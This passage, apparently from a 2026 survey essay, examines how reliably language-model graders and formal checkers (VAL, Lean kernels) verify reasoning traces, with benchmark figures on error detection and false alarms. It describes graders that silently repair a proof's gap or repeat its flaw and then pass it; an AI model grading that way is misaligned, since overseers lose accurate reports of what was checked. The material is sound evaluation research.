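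Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured how often standard checks detect dependence between tests. They simulated four tests, two of which depended on each other when a patient had the disease, under 504 combinations of conditions. The checks identified the correct pair 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. In a quarter to a third of cases, they found no problem with the overall fit.

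The resulting errors make dependent tests look better than they are. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the method typically overestimated the catch rates of the two dependent tests by about 9 percentage points, and in some conditions by nearly 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was. Similarly, a panel of graders with shared blind spots would look more accurate than it is and make the traces seem less flawed than they are.

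### Current use on language models

Researchers now apply Dawid and Skene's method to language-model judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to measure how uncertain a panel's verdict is, and chooses whichever of the two mirror solutions agrees more with the majority vote. On the 281 arithmetic traces, this rule would select the wrong solution, mainly because the majority passed 189 traces that only GPT-4-Turbo flagged. The paper also notes that vote entropy, a common measure of disagreement, is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, whether the panel is right or wrong.

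The method also sorts items into separate classes, such as flawed and sound, but the quality of reasoning may vary gradually, from a small omission to a fatal error. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when it does, the method loses accuracy that more items can't restore.

Newer methods also try to estimate the dependence between judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes one, CARE, which models judges' biases and correlations without labels. Albert and Dodd's warning suggests caution, since a small panel's verdicts may not reveal which model of dependence is right. *Latent Class Analysis* discusses a different remedy, establishing the true condition of some patients and including those results in the analysis. For graders, this means asking experts to label some traces, including ones on which every grader agrees.

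## Fourth view: the last checker must not be a language model

Experts are slow at labeling traces and sometimes make mistakes. On the fourth view, a small program that applies fixed rules should do the final check. Users have to verify only once that the program is correct. After that, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the reasoning, because a correct program won't pass more flawed reasoning when the problems get harder or the writing gets more persuasive. Blind spots that graders share don't matter either, because no grader's verdict affects the result.

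### Planning problems and puzzles

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made this case early. His essay *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) treats a language model as a source of candidate answers that an external verifier has to check. His field, automated planning, has had such verifiers for decades. In the toy problem Blocksworld, for example, block A might start on top of block B, and the goal might be to put B on top of A. A program called VAL, which cannot make plans itself, goes through a proposed plan one action at a time, checks that each action is possible in the current state, updates the state, and compares the final state with the goal. It rejects a plan that starts by picking up B, because A is on top of it.

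In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Kambhampati's group found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 planned poorly on their own, and that GPT-4 produced better plans when an external verifier pointed out its errors. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared such feedback with the model's own critique on planning, constraint problems, and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The models were bad at judging whether a solution was correct, at describing what was wrong with it, and at using the description. These errors compounded, so a model that critiqued itself often did worse than one that gave its first guess. An external verifier improved the results, and it didn't need to give detailed feedback. It was enough to let the model guess many times and have the verifier pick out a correct guess.

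Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. There is then a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts is correct, and a verifier that makes no mistakes will find it. If a grader instead passes every correct solution but also 10% of the wrong ones, the first solution it passes is correct only 34% of the time, and further attempts don't change that.

Kambhampati also argues that many of the more optimistic reports about self-critique came from tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, where the poor critiques went undetected because nobody can write a verifier.

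The experiments are now dated. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, solved nearly all of the group's ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of those written in disguised vocabulary. Developers have since trained models to find errors, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, so the finding that self-critique makes results worse no longer holds in general. A verifier that never passes a wrong plan keeps its advantage as models improve, and researchers still use such verifiers. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), for example, describes a system that trains a model on plans that VAL has accepted.

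*SokoBench* (2026) combines reasoning models with external programs on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. People wrote and verified the formal rules of the game. The model describes each puzzle in the same formal language, one program checks that the description is well formed, and another, the planner, finds the best solution. But a well-formed description can still put a wall in the wrong place, and the planner would then return a correct solution to a different puzzle.

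### How a proof assistant works

Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematical reasoning. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

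A Lean user supplies a statement and a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every inference in the proof. Suppose *h* proves "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even" and *k* proves that *n* is divisible by 4. Applying *h* to *k* gives a proof that *n* is even. The kernel only has to confirm that *k* proves exactly the condition *h* requires. If *k* proved that *n* is divisible by 3, the kernel would reject the step. The kernel checks all the steps in a long proof the same way, however many there are. Users don't need to trust the tools that find the proof, including language models, because the kernel checks their output.

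The main obstacle to formal proof used to be the amount of work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 language models became able to do most of this work. Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. AI generated its 13 million lines in 11 days.

Formalisation can also expose errors that readers missed, because a formal proof cannot contain vague steps. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, translated a number theory paper into Lean without help from language models and found many errors and omissions in the paper's informal proof.

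### Whether the kernel is correct

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's kernel that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. An outdated version of an independent kernel also accepted the disproof. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had passed. Soon afterwards, a search with an OpenAI model produced such cases. It found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent kernel caught all of them. These cases came from a deliberate hunt for bugs, so they don't show how often a second kernel helps in ordinary use.

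A stronger remedy is to prove that a kernel is correct. Claude, closely supervised by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, wrote a kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. This illustrates the fourth view well because a language model wrote both the kernel and the proof, but nobody has to trust the model to know that they are correct.

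*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes what users must still trust. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and the proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program may also have bugs. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would then have to pass checkers built with two unrelated compilers.

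*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the Lean community turned to con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

No kernel can check whether a formal statement is the one the author meant. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

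This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the statement would be trivially true, and a proof of it would pass every kernel.

The Xena Project recommends four checks before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. The first three are mechanical checks in which the user compiles the code, lists the axioms it assumes (otherwise a proof could assume its conclusion), and checks the proof with a second kernel. The fourth is to read the formal statement and compare it with the claim in the paper. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, and to use stricter tools for them than for honest attempts.

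Mismatches are common enough to matter. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code existed could easily assume so. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture.

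Another example is a claimed proof that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean code and found no gaps and no unusual axioms. But the theorems guarantee an answer to every puzzle only if the method can combine as many clues at once as the puzzle requires. The proposed fast algorithm never combines more than four, and it failed to decide some puzzles with only 16 variables. The Lean proofs are valid, but they do not imply that P = NP.

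### What people had to read in three results from 2026

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that one can travel along the edges from any corner to any other in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and the dimension. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof with a Lean certificate. Kalai (2026), who ran a large online collaboration on the problem in 2010, discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result because of the certificate, without looking at the proof.

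Nobody can test this disproof by building the example, because the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, according to Huiberts, who cites an AI model. The proof is therefore the only evidence, and readers have to confirm that its formal definitions of a polytope, its sides and its paths are the usual ones. People also have to judge what the result means in practice. The conjecture mattered because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner of a polytope, but Huiberts points out that real implementations use tricks that the conjecture doesn't account for.

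The second result is Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem in December 2026. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (here, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that does not. Two words in the statement need particular care:

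- **Hilbert.** Mathematicians found such operators on Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s. A formal statement that required only a Banach space would be true but old.
- **Closed.** Applying an operator repeatedly to one vector, and taking all finite combinations of the results, always gives a subspace that the operator maps into itself. In a Hilbert space of this kind it is never the whole space, but it need not be closed. Without "closed", the claim that Claude's operator has no such subspace would be false.

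*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) replaced each of Anthropic's definitions with terms from Mathlib, the expert-checked main library for Lean, and confirmed both points. As a control, the auditors deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the proof no longer passed. Three kernels accepted the original proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

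Anthropic's four papers from November 2026 are about lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data against quantum computers. Their most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problems get larger. Lean can check a theorem about how the running time grows, but this doesn't settle whether the encryption standards now in use are safe.

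Cryptographers had to work out what the new attack means for the current US standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs far more computation against those standards than the best older attacks do, and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to a file on "departures" in Anthropic's repository and warns that a correct formal proof need not be equivalent to every claim in a paper.

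Mathematicians now give a Lean proof much more weight than an AI-written proof in ordinary language. In December 2026 OpenAI released two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but only one had a Lean proof. The other used a theory that Kim Morrison had helped to develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that this second disproof might be nonsense because it had not been formalised, and started a project to formalise it. There is some reason for this caution. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a note in OpenAI's repository that some of the unformalised results "could have issues", and a sign error by OpenAI's model had led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

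### Checking a trace step by step

Most traces are in ordinary language, so a program can check them only after someone has translated them. In the arithmetic trace from the beginning, two sign errors cancel and the answer is still 792. A translator turns the trace's third step into two claims, −3 × −1 = −3 and −3 × 12 = 36, and a program finds that both are false.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) runs formal logic checks while the model is still writing, so the model can correct a faulty step before building on it. Other systems translate each step into Lean and have Lean's kernel check it.

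*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) checks outputs with ordinary code instead of a language model. A language model first writes candidate functions that each test some property of an output. A search procedure then revises and combines them to find a small set that correct outputs pass and incorrect ones fail. Across tests in mathematics, coding, function calling and instruction following, the search raised the F1 score by up to 55.0 points over the model's first set of checks. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a checker finds most of the relevant cases with few false positives. Giving a model the finished checks as a tool raised its accuracy by up to 17.0 points.

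These are the best cases. The model's first translation can also be poor, since its checks must have scored 45 or less in the case with the larger figure, given that F1 cannot exceed 100. The search also needs examples with known correct verdicts to identify which set of checks comes closest. The finished checks run without a language model, but their quality depends on trusted labels, as in the second view.

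Checking steps separately is also weaker than checking a complete formal proof. Suppose a model tries to prove a claim about every prime number but forgets 2 and proves it only for odd primes. In a complete Lean proof, the kernel would reject the conclusion because a case is missing. If a system translates and checks each step separately, every step may pass. *Grading the Graders* raises this objection to a method that checks steps in Lean, because the kernel checks the proofs but the model under test still writes the statements and decides which cases they cover. The paper also describes a verifier that judged all 42 of its test cases correctly but, in use, received the wrong subproblems from the model it was checking. All the failures in the paper's survey came from what the verifier had to work with, not from the verifier's judgment.

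### The translation problem

The main objection to the fourth view is that most reasoning has no formal statement to check. No proof assistant can confirm that a diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms, or that a summary of a contract is fair. Kambhampati's group expects real applications to need a collection of partial checkers, each testing the criteria it has access to. A solution would count as verified when it passed all of them. This is useful, but the checkers would still miss any error that none of their criteria cover.

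When a formal statement is possible, a language model often writes it, and another may compare it with the original. The regress then returns, because the translation itself needs checking. If the first model repairs a faulty step without flagging it, or replaces a hard claim with an easier one, the kernel passes something that the trace never established. The second model can miss the change for the same reasons that a grader misses an error in the trace.

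Defenders of the view can reply that the remaining question is much smaller and that people can answer it. To rely on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader has to check only one short statement and the definitions behind it, because the kernel checks the other 13 million lines. A reader can also test the statement, as the auditors did when they removed "closed", or see whether known facts follow from the definitions.

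The question is smaller for some subjects than for others. Axiom, an AI company, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The Xena Project estimates that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them. This is decent evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

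With a complete proof, a person only has to compare one main statement with the original claim. If a model translates a fifty-step trace one step at a time, the person has to compare fifty statements with the original steps and also check that together they establish the answer. That may still be easier than judging the reasoning itself, but it saves much less work.

People also make mistakes when they compare formal and informal statements. After reading the Xena Project's advice, the owners of a website checked the 26 Lean files behind its mathematical claims. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but that thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

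## Whether models can find the errors in a trace

Most traces are never checked by a proof assistant, so a person or a language model has to read them and look for mistakes. The first view depends on how well models do this, because a second checker can only examine a mistake that the first one has reported.

### Simple puzzles

BIG-Bench Mistake, the dataset of 2,186 PaLM 2 traces, covers five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects that people swap, ordering items from clues (logical deduction), multi-step arithmetic and Dyck languages. For four of them, at least three annotators without special knowledge looked for the first wrong step in each trace. They almost always agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.979 on every task.

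Tyen and colleagues gave the same job to five language models. A model had to name the first wrong step exactly, or correctly report that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, did this for only 52.9% of the traces.

GPT-4 reached that score, 52.9%, with the best of three prompts. It judged each step in a separate call, seeing only the trace up to that point and answering yes or no. It scored 43.4% when it also wrote out its reasoning about each step, and 39.8% when it read the whole trace and immediately named a step. Writing out the reasoning raised its score on shuffled objects from 65% to 91% but lowered it on logical deduction from 68% to 10%. Its results on a related measure imply that it found no error in most of the flawed logical deduction traces.

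Models were better at detecting errors than at locating them. GPT-4-Turbo flagged 89% of the flawed arithmetic traces in the three-model panel described earlier, but in this test it gave the exact location of the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, for at most 43% of the arithmetic traces.

When Tyen and colleagues told models where the first mistake was, the models could usually correct it, and performance improved on all five tasks. The main obstacle was therefore finding the mistake. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a large prompted model, so even in 2023 the difficulty was partly due to a lack of training.

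### How false alarms add up

Judging steps separately had a cost. Tyen and colleagues found that their more detailed prompts wrongly flagged many more of the sound traces. They suggest that each extra call gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a grader flags a sound step with probability *e*, and its false alarms are independent, it rejects a sound trace of *n* steps with probability

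1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 50, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Other lengths and rates give these results:

| Steps in a sound trace | Rejected at 0.1% per step | Rejected at 1% per step | Rejected at 5% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 25 | 2% | 22% | 72% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

The traces in BIG-Bench Mistake average between 5 and 25 steps, depending on the task, but recent reasoning models write much longer ones. For *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,920 traces from Nemotron 3 Super on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and these average 154 steps. At that length, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would reject 79% of sound traces. To reject only 5%, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound step in 3,000.

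False alarms also make errors harder to locate. If the first real mistake is in step 40, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of sound steps has a 32% chance of flagging one before it gets there.

The formula probably overstates how many traces will contain a false alarm, because a grader that misunderstands a problem may raise several in the same trace and none in the next. It still shows why 99% accuracy per step can be too low for a long trace.

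### The same puzzles in 2026

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with newer models trained to reason at length. The best was o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. It scored between 82.7% and 92.0% on four tasks and 64.3% on word sorting.

Their comparison makes the progress look larger than it was, because their GPT-4 scores match those from the whole-trace prompt in the 2023 study. GPT-4 did much better on some tasks with the other prompts:

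| Task | GPT-4, whole-trace prompt | GPT-4, best of three prompts | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17% | 44% | 89% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 68% | 83% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44% | 44% | 91% |
| Shuffled objects | 62% | 91% | 92% |
| Word sorting | 35% | 44% | 64% |

The middle column slightly favours GPT-4 because it shows the score from the best prompt for each task, chosen after the results were known. o3 still leads by a wide margin on every task except shuffled objects, where it is about one point ahead.

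o3 still failed on more than a third of the word-sorting traces, although untrained annotators agreed about nearly all of them. On arithmetic, five quite different models scored between 89% and 92%, which may mean that a few of the labels are wrong and that the task is close to its limit.

These scores are a poor measure of false alarms, because only 142 of the 1,200 traces in the four tasks with human labels are sound. Logical deduction has just 6 sound traces, so a grader could reject all of them and lose only two percentage points on that task.

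### Planted errors and missing steps

Mittal and Arike (2026) measured false alarms directly in *C²-Faith*. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human annotators had approved every step. In each one, a language model rewrote a step near the middle so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". The researchers chose which step to change, so they knew where the error was.

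Three models from 2025 graded the results in two tests. In the first, the grader saw one step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In the second, it read the whole trace and named the first faulty step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tests on the original solutions, where any reported fault is a false alarm.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
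| Single step: altered steps caught | 83% | 95% | 92% |
| Single step: sound steps flagged | 11% | 30% | 10% |
| Whole trace: altered traces flagged | 89% | 88% | 94% |
| Whole trace: altered step named correctly | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| Whole trace: sound traces flagged | 55% | 49% | 40% |

The catch rates on whole traces are less impressive when compared with the false alarms. A grader that flags 89% of the altered traces and 55% of the sound ones has a balanced accuracy of only 67%. The three models had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 77% when they read whole traces, and 83% to 91% when they judged one step. This supports the first view, that a narrower task is easier, but the researchers had already chosen which step to show. A real system would have to find that step or check every step.

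Checking every step separately would again let false alarms accumulate. The median trace has 13 steps. If o4-mini judged each step separately, and its 10.4% false alarm rate applied independently to each, it would reject about three quarters of the sound traces. It rejected 40% when it read each trace as a whole.

All three graders tended to name a step earlier than the real error, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. When they flagged an altered trace, the step they named was within two steps of the error 76% to 81% of the time. That may be enough to show a human reader where to look, but an automatic system that repairs the named step would often change a correct one.

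Errors in words were harder to catch than errors in symbols. In the single-step test, o4-mini caught 93% of changed numbers and 95% of changed operators, but only 81% of steps that the other model had moderately rewritten. The steps it caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed. Symbols are easier to check against earlier steps than sentences, which can sound right without following from those steps.

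Mittal and Arike also tested whether graders notice missing reasoning. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and asked graders to rate the completeness of the remaining trace from 0 to 4. They compared these ratings with reference scores from GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps. Even with 70% of those steps gone, the graders gave average scores between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference average of 2.2. Their scores also correlated only weakly with the reference scores, with rank correlations of at most 0.33. Scores from GPT-4.1 are only a rough standard, but the general pattern is still believable because a model that can easily fill in a missing step may not notice that it is missing.

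Planted errors could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. After the altered step, the trace continues with the original argument, so a grader may detect that the later steps don't fit the altered one. When a model makes its own mistake, the later steps usually build on it.

### Natural errors, from school problems to olympiads

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions, some with natural errors, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. According to *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the benchmark scores a grader by the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of sound solutions it passes, and the share of flawed ones in which it identifies the first wrong step. Other papers call this score *balanced F1*. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a grader can't score well by passing everything.

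When *ProcessBench* appeared in late 2024, the best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was competitive with GPT-4o but behind o1-mini, an early reasoning model. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports newer results on the benchmark's easiest part, grade-school problems from GSM8K. Qwen2.5 32B, an older model, passed 98% of the sound solutions but located only 46% of the errors, for a balanced F1 of 63. DeepSeek-V3.2 located 81% of the errors but also flagged 21% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 80.

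The paper's method, PRO, separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. It reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's false alarms to 5% without lowering the share of errors the model located. So on simple problems, a better procedure can remove many of a stricter model's false alarms.

Hard2Verify is much harder. Pandit and colleagues chose 80 recent problems from ten competitions, most requiring an open-ended answer such as a proof, and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a strong process reward model, scored a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 at locating errors on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 and 2.5 respectively.

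The table gives balanced accuracy on three tasks, where passing everything would score 50%.

| Grader | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Locating the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 90% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 86% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 84% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 78% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 57% | 49% |

Every grader in the table did best when grading whole solutions. The weaker graders failed mainly by passing nearly every step. In one solution to a problem from the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The human annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, accepted it.

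Models were often better at locating the first error when asked for a verdict on every step, with the first step marked wrong taken as the answer, than when asked for the location directly. GPT-5 went from 71% to 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52% to 66%, though some weaker models did worse. This doesn't contradict the earlier problem with step-by-step prompts, because here the grader read the complete solution and returned all its verdicts together, and the solutions averaged only about nine steps.

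Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving, the first view's central premise. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each grade their own solutions. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the researchers take as grounds for optimism.

This is weaker support than it seems, because a grader that passed every step would score as well as the model does at solving, without detecting any errors. A higher score shows only that the grader flagged more wrong steps than correct ones.

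### Newer models and repeated runs

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on Hard2Verify with the original prompt. Its balanced F1 for judging steps was 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 in the original study. When they used their own, more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5.

The last figure is well below the 83.1 that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro reached, but this doesn't show that Google's models became worse at grading, because the two studies used different prompts. Wang and colleagues told graders to report only specific, well-grounded faults, which may have discouraged them from flagging doubtful steps. Both studies tested the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored at least five points lower with the newer prompt.

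Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. A model can also find more errors than it reports in a single run. When three runs of gpt-oss-120b graded the same solution and then discussed the faults they had reported, the score rose from about 69 for the best single run to 82.3. Nearly all of the gain came from catching more wrong steps.

The benefit of multiple runs depends heavily on how their results are combined. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes among up to 16 quick runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20b and gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found that voting also did badly in their tests, because the runs flagged different steps and few steps reached a majority. Pooling every reported fault gave most of the benefit. Pooling works here because often only one run finds a real error, but it also keeps every run's false alarms.

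Giving a grader more time to reason also helped. From the low to the high reasoning setting, balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120b and from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20b.

Wang and colleagues then tried a panel of open models on the 1,920 AIME traces. The panel reported a fault in 97% of the traces with a wrong answer, but also in 33% of those with a right answer. Some of the traces with a right answer contain real mistakes that did not affect it, but nobody checked how many.

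They also tested whether the reports were useful by having Nemotron 3 Super try again on all 877 flagged traces. The original traces were right 57.6% of the time. The model got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, though part of that gain may come from having a second attempt. It got 76.2% right when also told what was wrong with the steps and how serious the faults were, so describing the faults helped more than locating them alone.

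### Graders that repeat a flaw or repair it

In real use, a grader often has no reference solution or marking scheme to compare a proof with. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without either. It used three collections of model-written proofs that human experts had graded: IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. In the two collections with marks from 0 to 7, a proof counted as correct only if it had full marks.

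Balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The smaller models did worse mainly because they passed more flawed proofs. Their false pass rate was on average 13.3 percentage points higher than that of the two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while their false alarm rate was only 1.1 points higher.

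Changing the prompt could matter more than changing the model. One prompt, which demanded a strict check of each step, lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting by 27.3 points. The other models also did worse with it. Graders given this prompt passed almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader focused on single steps may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves an apparent gap.

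They also read through false passes and found two common patterns:

- **Repeating the flaw.** A proof combined two inequalities in a way that the rules of algebra don't allow. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, went through the same combination itself and accepted it.
- **Repairing the flaw.** Another proof left out part of a case analysis. The grader supplied an argument of its own for the missing part and passed the proof, without mentioning that the original had a gap.

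A model that fills in a proof's gaps as it reads may understand the mathematics well, but it grades the repaired proof instead of the one it received. Better problem-solving could make this worse, since a stronger model can fill more gaps.

One of the researchers' remedies, the "Proof Repair" prompt, uses the habit by asking the grader to fix the proof and then reject the original if it needed any substantial changes. Other prompts tell the grader to look for false lemmas, unjustified claims or conclusions that don't follow. With a set of twelve such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found the errors in 137 of 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench. An error counted as found if at least one prompt led to it.

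This result needs caution because the experiment relied on three language models, with only a brief human check. Human experts had marked the proofs but not described the errors, so GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions, using a correct proof and the marking scheme. The researchers inspected 15 of the 140 descriptions. Even if all 15 were right, as many as 18% of the full set could still be wrong. Then gpt-oss-120b judged whether its own findings matched the descriptions, and Claude Code kept revising the prompts until they did.

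The prompts also rejected too many correct proofs for normal use. Individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of them, and rejecting every proof that any of the twelve prompts rejected would exclude more. Naik and colleagues then built a balanced set of twelve calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and passed a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised the balanced accuracy of the open models by up to 9.1 points. The comparison used the human marks, and the improvement carried over to models and datasets that had not been used to choose the prompts, so it is much firmer evidence than the 137 errors out of 140.

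### What else changes a grader's verdict

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, examined the grader's own reasoning on IMO-GradingBench and a set of graded Putnam solutions. Telling a model to reason freely before giving a mark made little difference to its agreement with human graders and often made its marks less consistent. Giving the reasoning a fixed structure usually improved agreement, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

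This is consistent with the gains Pandit and colleagues measured from longer reasoning. Extra reasoning helps when the grader uses it to examine the steps, but a model can also use it to justify accepting a proof, as in the two patterns above.

Comparing the solution with a reference answer was the most reliable method in the workshop paper. It was among the three best methods for all five models, and the best for three, but it cannot be used for a problem that nobody has solved. Debate and other multi-stage procedures did worse than simpler ones. This counts against debate as researchers currently implement it, but not against the theoretical protocols, which assume that both sides play well.

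*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the team behind MathArena, a site that tests models on new competitions, graded solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave a mark. If the three marks were within a point of one another, the team took the lowest, because in its experience models mark too generously. Small problems in the marking scheme's wording often misled the models and were a major cause of their disagreements with people. The team also reviewed every solution by hand.

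The choice of grader can change how capable a model appears. In *MathNet* (2026), four older models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad-level problems. GPT-4.1 gave it 31%, Llama 4 gave it 72%, and human experts gave it 47%. The four graders' average was 46%, but it was close to the experts' score only because generous and strict grades happened to cancel out. The graders ranked the tested models in broadly the same order as the experts did, so they were more useful for comparing models than for measuring any one model's ability.

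### Whether grading has kept pace with solving

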